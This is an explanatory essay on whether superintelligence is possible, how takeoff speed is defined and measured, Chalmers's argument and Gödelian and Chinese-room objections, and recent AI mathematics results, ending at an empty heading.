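# Whether superintelligence is possible, and whether the case for studying AI's social impact in advance depends on takeoff speed

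## What superintelligence, takeoff and advance study mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every form of mental work. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued since the 1960s over whether machines could attain it and how quickly. The question of speed is about "takeoff", the passage to superintelligence from human-level AI, meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Governments, firms and universities have to decide how much effort to put now into the social effects of machines that nobody has yet built, so a further question is whether the case for studying those effects in advance depends on how fast takeoff would be.

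Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Superintelligence could be possible and still arrive slowly, if each improvement took longer to find than the last. It could also be impossible while AI transforms society anyway. Suppose no machine can ever reason much better than the best human specialists, but any firm can rent the equivalent of a competent accountant, programmer or paralegal for pennies an hour. Wages, schooling and the tax base would still change greatly. Brundage (2015) similarly argued in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that AI already touched billions of lives every day, so how people design and govern it may matter whether or not superintelligence ever comes. Only the question of takeoff speed strictly depends on another, because there can be no takeoff if superintelligence is impossible. Doubting superintelligence or a sudden takeoff is therefore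 not enough reason to ignore AI's social effects.

### Where the idea comes from

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he expected it to design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By "singularity" he meant a point past which the old ways of predicting human affairs stop working.

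In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the human brain's processing power at between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations per second. He then extrapolated the growth of computer speed and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* focused more on what would happen after human-level AI arrived: how fast the takeoff would be, who would control the result, and whether anyone could. The book also brought the subject to a wide audience. As Brundage recounts, Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe.

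### Superintelligence and its forms

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect far above human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it cannot draft a contract or comfort a child. Bostrom had earlier written that a superintelligence would have to master fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He had also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. He left open whether a superintelligence would be made of computer chips, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would be conscious.

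The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A copy of a good lawyer's mind running at a thousand times human speed would do more than two and a half years of thinking in one calendar day, and the outside world would seem almost frozen to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, such as a million copies of one engineer, each assigned a different component of a power station. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, however long they take. Bostrom draws a comparison with other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not produce a proof in number theory even if they had more time or there were more of them.

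The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Parallel work is useful when a task can be split into parts, though the workers still have to communicate. Bostrom accepts these differences in what he calls "direct reach" but holds that the forms have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others.

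Some claims that superintelligence is impossible apply to only one of its forms. A person may doubt that any thinking could be far better than the best human thinking and still accept that a million tireless copies of a good engineer could outperform any existing engineering firm. Whether those copies together count as a superintelligence depends on how well they combine their work and across how many fields. Today's corporations also combine many intellects, but they don't qualify because they cover too few fields.

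Since September 2026 the term has also had a much looser meaning in the United States. An executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026), the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. A program that recommends films fits that description. The order also calls for a proposed legal definition within 60 days, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An official reference to "super intelligence" in late 2026 is therefore not evidence that anyone has built, or believes they have built, an intellect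 of Bostrom's kind.

### Rival definitions of takeoff

Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three bands by duration. According to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Other writers draw the lines elsewhere and often drop the middle band. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a "hard" takeoff of minutes, hours or days with a "soft" one of perhaps many months or years. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades. Under a simpler convention, a fast or hard takeoff takes about a year or less and a slow or soft one several years or more, so part of Bostrom's moderate band counts as fast.

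In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by its effect on the economy instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be by far the fastest economic growth on record, and its name has misled many readers into picturing something gentle.

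Anyone can apply Christiano's test to the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output for any doubling that took n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or fewer. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when farming began. The figures for those periods are rough. On this evidence, the world economy has nearly always sped up gradually enough to pass the test, including during the Industrial Revolution.

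Measuring takeoff speed by elapsed time and measuring it by economic growth can give opposite results for the same events. In the imagined timeline below, laboratories reach human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050. Cost and licensing rules keep the systems out of most workplaces until 2050, and the economy grows at 3 per cent a year until then.

| Start of year | Best AI in laboratories | World output (2030 = 100) |
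|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Human-level | 100 |
| 2040 | Above the best humans in some sciences | 134 |
| 2046 | Above the best humans in most fields | 160 |
| 2050 | Superintelligent, and entering general use | 181 |
| 2051 | Superintelligent, in general use | 361 |

This takeoff lasts two decades, which is slow for Bostrom and for nearly everyone else. It is not slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles during 2050 after growing by only about 13 per cent over the previous four years. A takeoff can also be fast in calendar time but slow by Christiano's test. This would happen if weaker AI doubled the economy between 2026 and 2030, and human-level AI then became superintelligent in a weekend.

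*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, explains the timeline by suggesting that AI may contribute so little to total output at first that even steady, rapid growth in its share goes unnoticed until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the post illustrates this with a model in which AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was barely above 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, a four-year doubling has therefore just finished when the one-year doubling starts, and takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when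 AI output is only an eighth of human output. Takeoff is then no longer slow, because the total has hardly grown in the preceding years. In this model, whether takeoff is slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year.

Tom Davidson uses a third measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them. He gives about a 50 per cent chance that this takes less than three years. When he counts only tasks in AI research, again from 20 to 100 per cent, the chance falls to about 30 per cent. The underlying forecast is the same, but he expects AI research to be automated ahead of the rest of the economy, so the period being measured starts earlier. Davidson's takeoff also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins,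 at AI that can do all human cognitive work, so a "three-year" takeoff would cover a different period in each source. Bostrom's own model also allows a choice of endpoint, since he marks one point at which a single system matches the whole of human civilisation and another at which it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

Calling a takeoff "fast" often implies two further claims, one about the shape of progress and the other about who makes it. In September 2021 Christiano debated takeoff with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the hard-takeoff view. The introduction to their exchange, *MIRI conversations: technology forecasting and gradualism*, presents Christiano's soft takeoff as a continuous build-up of investment and capability without huge jumps, and Yudkowsky's hard takeoff as a phase change. This contrast is about continuity,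 which is separate from speed. A hundred small improvements could carry AI from human level to superintelligence in six months. A single discovery could also lift AI abruptly to slightly above human level, after which researchers might take fifteen years to reach superintelligence.

Concentration refers to how many projects share the lead. Bostrom argues in his book that a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts this because he sees intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate mental tools, so no single improvement would let one project outrun everyone else. A fast takeoff need not have one winner, though people tend to assume it will because a short lead matters more when progress is quick. If the decisive method appeared in a public paper, a dozen firms could go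 through takeoff together in a few months. A slow takeoff could also have a single leader, since a government that controlled the supply of advanced chips could stay ahead through a takeoff of twenty years.

The speed of a takeoff limits how much time society has to respond. Its continuity affects how much warning people get, since they can learn about stronger systems from the weaker ones that small steps produce. Its concentration affects who holds power afterwards, and even a slow, visible takeoff could leave that power in very few hands.

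### Progress in laboratories and change in the world

Sarma stresses that takeoff speed, in the clock sense, is the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, and that the word "explosion" wrongly suggests an equally violent change in their surroundings. He also argues that if the systems have sound values, a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more care. That conclusion depends entirely on the premise about values, but the distinction between change in the machines and change in their surroundings holds even for badly designed systems.

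A capability developed in a laboratory affects most people's lives only after diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, governments and households. Many economists regard diffusion as a reason to expect slow change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and argue that forecasters disagree partly because they confuse the three. They cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to the need for deployment as well as capability. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, since they also report that framing alone can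 shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

Some social effects of AI can occur before it is widely adopted. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to adopt AI, but military power might shift if just one government has a system its rivals lack, even while most offices work as before.

### What advance study includes

Advance study is research on AI's social, economic, political and ethical effects done before they occur. It differs from forecasting, which tries to establish when a capability will appear. A labour researcher might assume that machines can do most paid work and ask what would happen to wages, how households without earnings would get an income, and what a state would tax instead of salaries. A political scientist might examine whether a government that no longer needs human soldiers or civil servants would still have reason to listen to its citizens, and which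 checks on its power could survive. Lawyers have to settle who pays when an autonomous system injures someone, and whether such a system can own property or sign a contract.

Advance study also includes the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious, so proof that a machine is superintelligent would not show whether anyone can wrong it. If some machines do have interests that count morally, existing institutions fit them badly. For example, the rule of one person, one vote is hard to apply to a being that can copy itself a million times before an election.

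Technical safety research, by contrast, studies the machine itself. It aims to build systems that reliably do what people intend, detect those that don't, and keep control when something goes wrong. Even complete success would leave most of the questions above unanswered. A superintelligence that faithfully obeyed its owner would be a technical success, but it would matter more than before who the owner was and what limits the law set on them. The two fields do overlap. A law that requires safety tests is useless without valid tests, and a method for training a system to enjoy serving people is both a technical result and an ethical problem.

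They also differ in the evidence available. Safety researchers can experiment on current models. Economists can't yet observe an economy with human-level AI, so they must rely on theory, earlier technologies and the first industries that AI affects. Bostrom's book shows that by 2014 the safety work was further ahead. Brundage praised its analysis of how to design safe systems but found its treatment of society clear but abstract. For instance, the book recommended collaboration between AI projects without explaining how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

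## The case that superintelligence is possible

I. J. Good assumed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could exist, and asked what it would do next. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set them out as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be human-level AI.
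2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war that destroys the computer industry. For Chalmers, human-level AI need only match an average person, but superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

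### Why human-level AI should be possible

Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that engineers could eventually copy a brain. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that follow physical laws. A close enough simulation of those parts would behave much as a person does, and so would have human-level intelligence. Engineers would not need a theory of intelligence to build it, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. In his later paper *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers guesses that it will take a century to simulate brain cells and their connections well, another for any finer structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

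Some philosophers, including John Searle, object that a simulated brain might have no understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. A machine that could design vaccines would affect the world whether or not it was conscious or understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose and others hold that the brain relies on physical processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since his argument does not require AI to run on an ordinary computer. The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical affects how the brain works. He sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

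Chalmers also argues from evolution. A process with no foresight produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that any creature able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so our existence is poor evidence that it was easy. Octopuses are better evidence, because their considerable intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers accepts much of this criticism, and in his reply he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

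### Getting past the human level

Chalmers's argument for getting from human-level AI to more intelligent AI relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because parents can't have a more intelligent child by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original.

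His strongest argument for human-level AI therefore does not, on its own, show that AI could surpass human level. Chalmers expects that researchers who could run and modify emulated brains would soon find another method that could go further. He also argues that, if human-level AI is possible, people should be able to produce it through machine learning or artificial evolution. Either method would probably be extendible. With machine learning, for example, people could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems are products of machine learning, and developers have repeatedly made them more capable by using larger networks, more data and more computing power. If this method produces human-level AI, the next round of improvements would probably make it more capable still.

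The argument depends most on the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence. This step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. AI that can improve AI could follow either pattern.

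Chalmers doubts that the gains would shrink like this. He says a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. The second argument is stronger, though it shows only that greater intelligence than ours is possible, not that each generation of AI would manage to design a more intelligent one. Turing's example shows that a small difference in ability mattered greatly at one moment, when decades of work in logic and electronics had made the computer possible.

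A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parallel that shows how much the thesis assumes. A "superteacher" better than all others at teaching would also be better at training teachers, and those teachers would train better ones still, so there should be a "teaching explosion", but hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and every pupil still has a human brain. AI designers can change the system itself as well as how it is trained, which is a reason to expect more from AI but doesn't establish how much more. Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on this question, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

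Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, which are unfavourable circumstances such as disasters or energy shortages, and motivational ones, in which people or the AI systems themselves could build something more intelligent but choose not to, or someone prevents them. He considers motivational defeaters more likely. When he raised the possibility of prevention at the West Point military academy, however, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would build such systems first. A successful worldwide ban would falsify a forecast that superintelligence is coming, but it would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

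### Running human-level AI faster and copying it

Chalmers also argues in his reply that greater speed and larger numbers of minds might together produce something very close to superintelligence, even if nobody can find much better algorithms than the brain's. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a digital copy of the whole team would have to run about 158 million times faster than the original to do this.

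Bostrom's 2014 book gives the usual reasons for thinking enormous speeds are possible. According to the extract in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Because nerve signals are slow, a brain that a signal must cross and return through within a hundredth of a second can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, or a ball roughly 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that time limit.

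These figures describe components, and a mind may run much more slowly than its parts. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the years when Nvidia's A100 and H100 were the leading AI chips, illustrates this with a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, a typical model performs about 200 large multiplications in sequence, each taking at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. That comes to 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second. One estimate in the discussion below the post puts this at about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. Newer or specialised chips can do better, but the advantage in this example is about twentyfold, far less than 10 million.

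Even a modest speed advantage would let an AI system do far more work than a person. Suppose a system does a competent engineer's job at 10 times human speed. It needs no sleep or weekends, so it can work all 168 hours of the week and complete 1,680 hours' worth of human work, as much as 42 engineers working 40 hours each. A thousand copies would do the work of 42,000 engineers, provided that the work divides into enough separate parts and there is enough hardware to run the copies.

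Copying also removes the need to train each new program. Raising and educating a human engineer takes more than twenty years, whereas a copied program starts with everything the original had learned. Bostrom adds that copies could exchange memories, so that each of a billion copies could know what all the others had learned in the past hour. Today's systems can't merge their experience so neatly and have to send one another messages.

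In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had used copying on this scale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for roughly 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If all of them ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work in under four days. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 41 a second for each agent, close to the post's estimate of 50. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, a sign of how much coordination such a group needs.

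This arithmetic doesn't show that the machine has better ideas per hour. If a lawyer has misunderstood a statute, a thousand copies of that lawyer will misunderstand it too. More hours do help when good ideas are rare but easy to recognise, because a large group can try many approaches and keep the one that works. This is often true in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. But for many of the hardest human problems, good ideas are hard to recognise. A government that received 10,000 plans for ending a civil war would have no quick way to tell which one would succeed.

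### Whether the human range is narrow

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate how far AI would have to go from matching a dull person to surpassing a brilliant one, because they usually picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he suggested, the two are at almost the same point, because their brains are nearly identical. An AI that climbed this longer scale at a steady rate would spend little time between them, and there is no particular reason it would stop at Einstein's level. Bostrom's book makes the same comparison.

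One argument for this view is that small biological differences can have large effects. Bostrom notes that human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet no chimpanzee has built a bicycle. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that some human groups have dominated others through small advantages in science, technology and planning, without any significant difference in their brains, citing the Spanish conquistadors. That example is weak evidence about intelligence, because the conquistadors were also helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies, but it does show that a group can win power over another without being cleverer.

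The history of AI is a more direct test of how wide the range of human ability is, and the answer varies by field. In chess, the range was wide for the programmers of the time. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat a human opponent in tournament chess, playing at the level of a modest club player. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Even then, according to the discussion of processor speeds, chess programs on ordinary computers were still rated about 2400 to 2500 on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, well below the champion.

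AI took about five years to make progress in mathematics similar to what had taken three decades in chess. In 2021 the best language models solved little more than half of the word problems in a primary-school-level test. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and by the end of 2026 AI was helping to settle questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. Progress was faster than in chess partly because companies spent far more on language models than anyone ever spent on chess programs. The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends on effort as well as on the width of the range, so a quick crossing doesn't prove that the range is narrow.

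The history better supports another part of Yudkowsky's claim. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the world champion's level. On rating lists, the best programs are now more than 700 points above the highest rating any human has achieved, although the comparison is rough because they mostly play one another. The best human chess was therefore far below the best possible chess. But any careful adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the room for improvement beyond the best humans has to be assessed field by field.

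### What AI does better than the best people

By 2025, AI had outperformed the best people in some contests with short, precisely defined problems. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest that September, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems in a separate AI track, while the winning university team solved eleven. The contest does not test whether competitors can find out what a client wants or keep a large system working for years, which professional programmers also have to do.

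In June 2025, an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the United States ranking on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. XBOW's staff reviewed the system's reports before submitting them. The ranking rewards the number of flaws reported as well as their seriousness, so the result partly reflects the system's speed and ability to run continuously, as in the example of the tireless engineer.

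AI systems long struggled with unfamiliar tasks. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that people could solve them without special knowledge but machines could not succeed by memorising examples. In 2024 GPT-4o, a leading language model, solved about 5 per cent of them. By that December OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5 per cent, using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet and his colleagues have since issued harder editions. Because scores rose so quickly before, a low score on a new edition is poor evidence of a lasting limit. But a system that does well on an old edition may still be unable to cope with some new situations.

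The strongest evidence from late 2026 comes from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below any given number is as close as possible to a well-known estimate. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true.

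Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added.

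The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had still not decided in December whether to award the prize. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Those rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is not a sign that anyone has found an error.

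Claude's share of the achievement is harder to judge. Anthropic had reported by August that an earlier attempt by Claude failed to settle the hypothesis, though it produced a related result. In the successful attempt, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admitted he had not yet mastered. Claude therefore did mathematics beyond the reach of an expert working on the same problem, but the episode doesn't show that it could have chosen the approach alone.

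Other headline results from the same months need more caution:

| Claim in 2026 | Status at the latest report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, 8 September | Published with a Lean proof; mathematicians believe it is correct | Whether people can learn much from it |
| Yang–Mills existence, OpenAI, 26 October | Accepted on 10 November by five outside physicists whom OpenAI convened | The written proof is unpublished, and the "mass gap" half of the problem is unsolved |
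| Navier–Stokes with no outside force, Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | No reported check from outside the team | A numerical calculation that the proof needs is unpublished |

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof runs to 166 pages. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Mathematicians had also been closing in on the problem for years and expected it to be the next of the institute's prize problems to be solved. The later paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University deals with a fluid that has no external force acting on it, which many mathematicians regard as the real problem, according to Faisal's *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

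The Yang–Mills result, which concerns the equations behind most of particle physics, also built on earlier human work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces it to techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban could have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the result is an example of what enough human-level ability can do. Witten sees no comparable foundation for the unsolved half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

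### From many fields to nearly all

These results make superintelligence more plausible because they show that the best human performance is not the limit in several demanding fields. They are also better evidence than the success of chess programs, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and its rivals are general-purpose models that also write software, translate documents and answer legal questions. A method that surpasses the best people at one of these tasks may, with further work, surpass them at others. A sceptic can no longer cite advanced mathematics as something machines can't do, and must explain why they couldn't do some other kind of thinking.

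But superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, must greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and the successes so far come mostly from fields where results are quick and reliable to check. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step, a contest judge runs the program, and an attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails. Developers can use such checks to train a system, and the system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Nobody can quickly check whether a school reform is wise or whether a patient's trust in a therapist is justified. Progress in those areas may be slower or need methods that nobody has found yet.

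Chalmers anticipated this difficulty and shows that his argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only an ability that can be used to build systems with more of that ability, such as programming skill, and a link between it and the other abilities people care about. He thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he leaves open how strong it is. If the link is strong, systems that are better at programming will also be better at diplomacy, for example, or at least able to build systems that are. If it is weak, machines could far surpass people in mathematics and still give mediocre advice on how to end a war.

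## The case that superintelligence is impossible or limited

Sceptics attack Chalmers's argument at different steps. Some reject its first premise because they deny that a machine could ever match a human mind. Others think "general intelligence" is a confused idea, so no machine could have more of it. Some accept human-level AI but expect progress to stop soon afterwards. The mildest critics claim only that today's methods will fail, which would delay superintelligence but not rule it out.

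An objection to superintelligence can matter without proving it impossible. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish people who regard an AI-driven transformation of humanity as inevitable, such as Vinge, from people who regard it as likely, such as Bostrom. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is probably feasible but that nobody can guarantee it. Reasonable doubt about its feasibility is enough to defeat Vinge's view, but only lowers the probability in Bostrom's.

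### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The oldest mathematical objection starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system S that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". The sentence would be false if S proved it. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

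The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, turned this into an argument that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules from fixed starting points, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, meaning that it never yields a contradiction, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce.
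3. A person who examines the system can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence.

The argument has a gap at step 3. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence, so a person must know that the system is consistent before they can be sure that the sentence is true and unprovable. If the system is supposed to describe the person's own reasoning, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes rather than policy, because people drop them once they notice them. That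 may be true of the contradictions people notice, but there may be others they haven't noticed. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence, in which case people would have the same limitation as machines.

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Roger Penrose tried to close the gap with this argument. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so I know F is sound, and so is the larger system consisting of F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system also captures my reasoning, and it can't prove that sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures all of my reasoning.

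Chalmers thinks the weakest point in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned this claim by pointing to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only what they regard as "unassailably" true should count, but McDermott found this standard too vague to separate real certainty from mistaken certainty. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, the logician Krajewski (2020) concludes, as Gödel did, that the theorems alone don't show that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel thought they showed that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

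Even a sound version of Lucas's Gödelian argument would do little to rule out superintelligence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence might still surpass every person in medicine, engineering and war. The limit matters little in practice for the proof checker Lean, for example. If Lean is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove, yet mathematicians have used it to verify a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

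### Understanding without performance, and performance without understanding

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that a computer program cannot understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, although he knows no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols by following rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

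Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and room rather than to the man alone. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese. The dispute continues, but we can assess whether superintelligence is possible without settling it, because Searle's story assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "AI can't be conscious" and "superintelligence is impossible" as separate objections. Searle's question matters more for whether people could wrong a machine.

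### Whether anyone can model a mind

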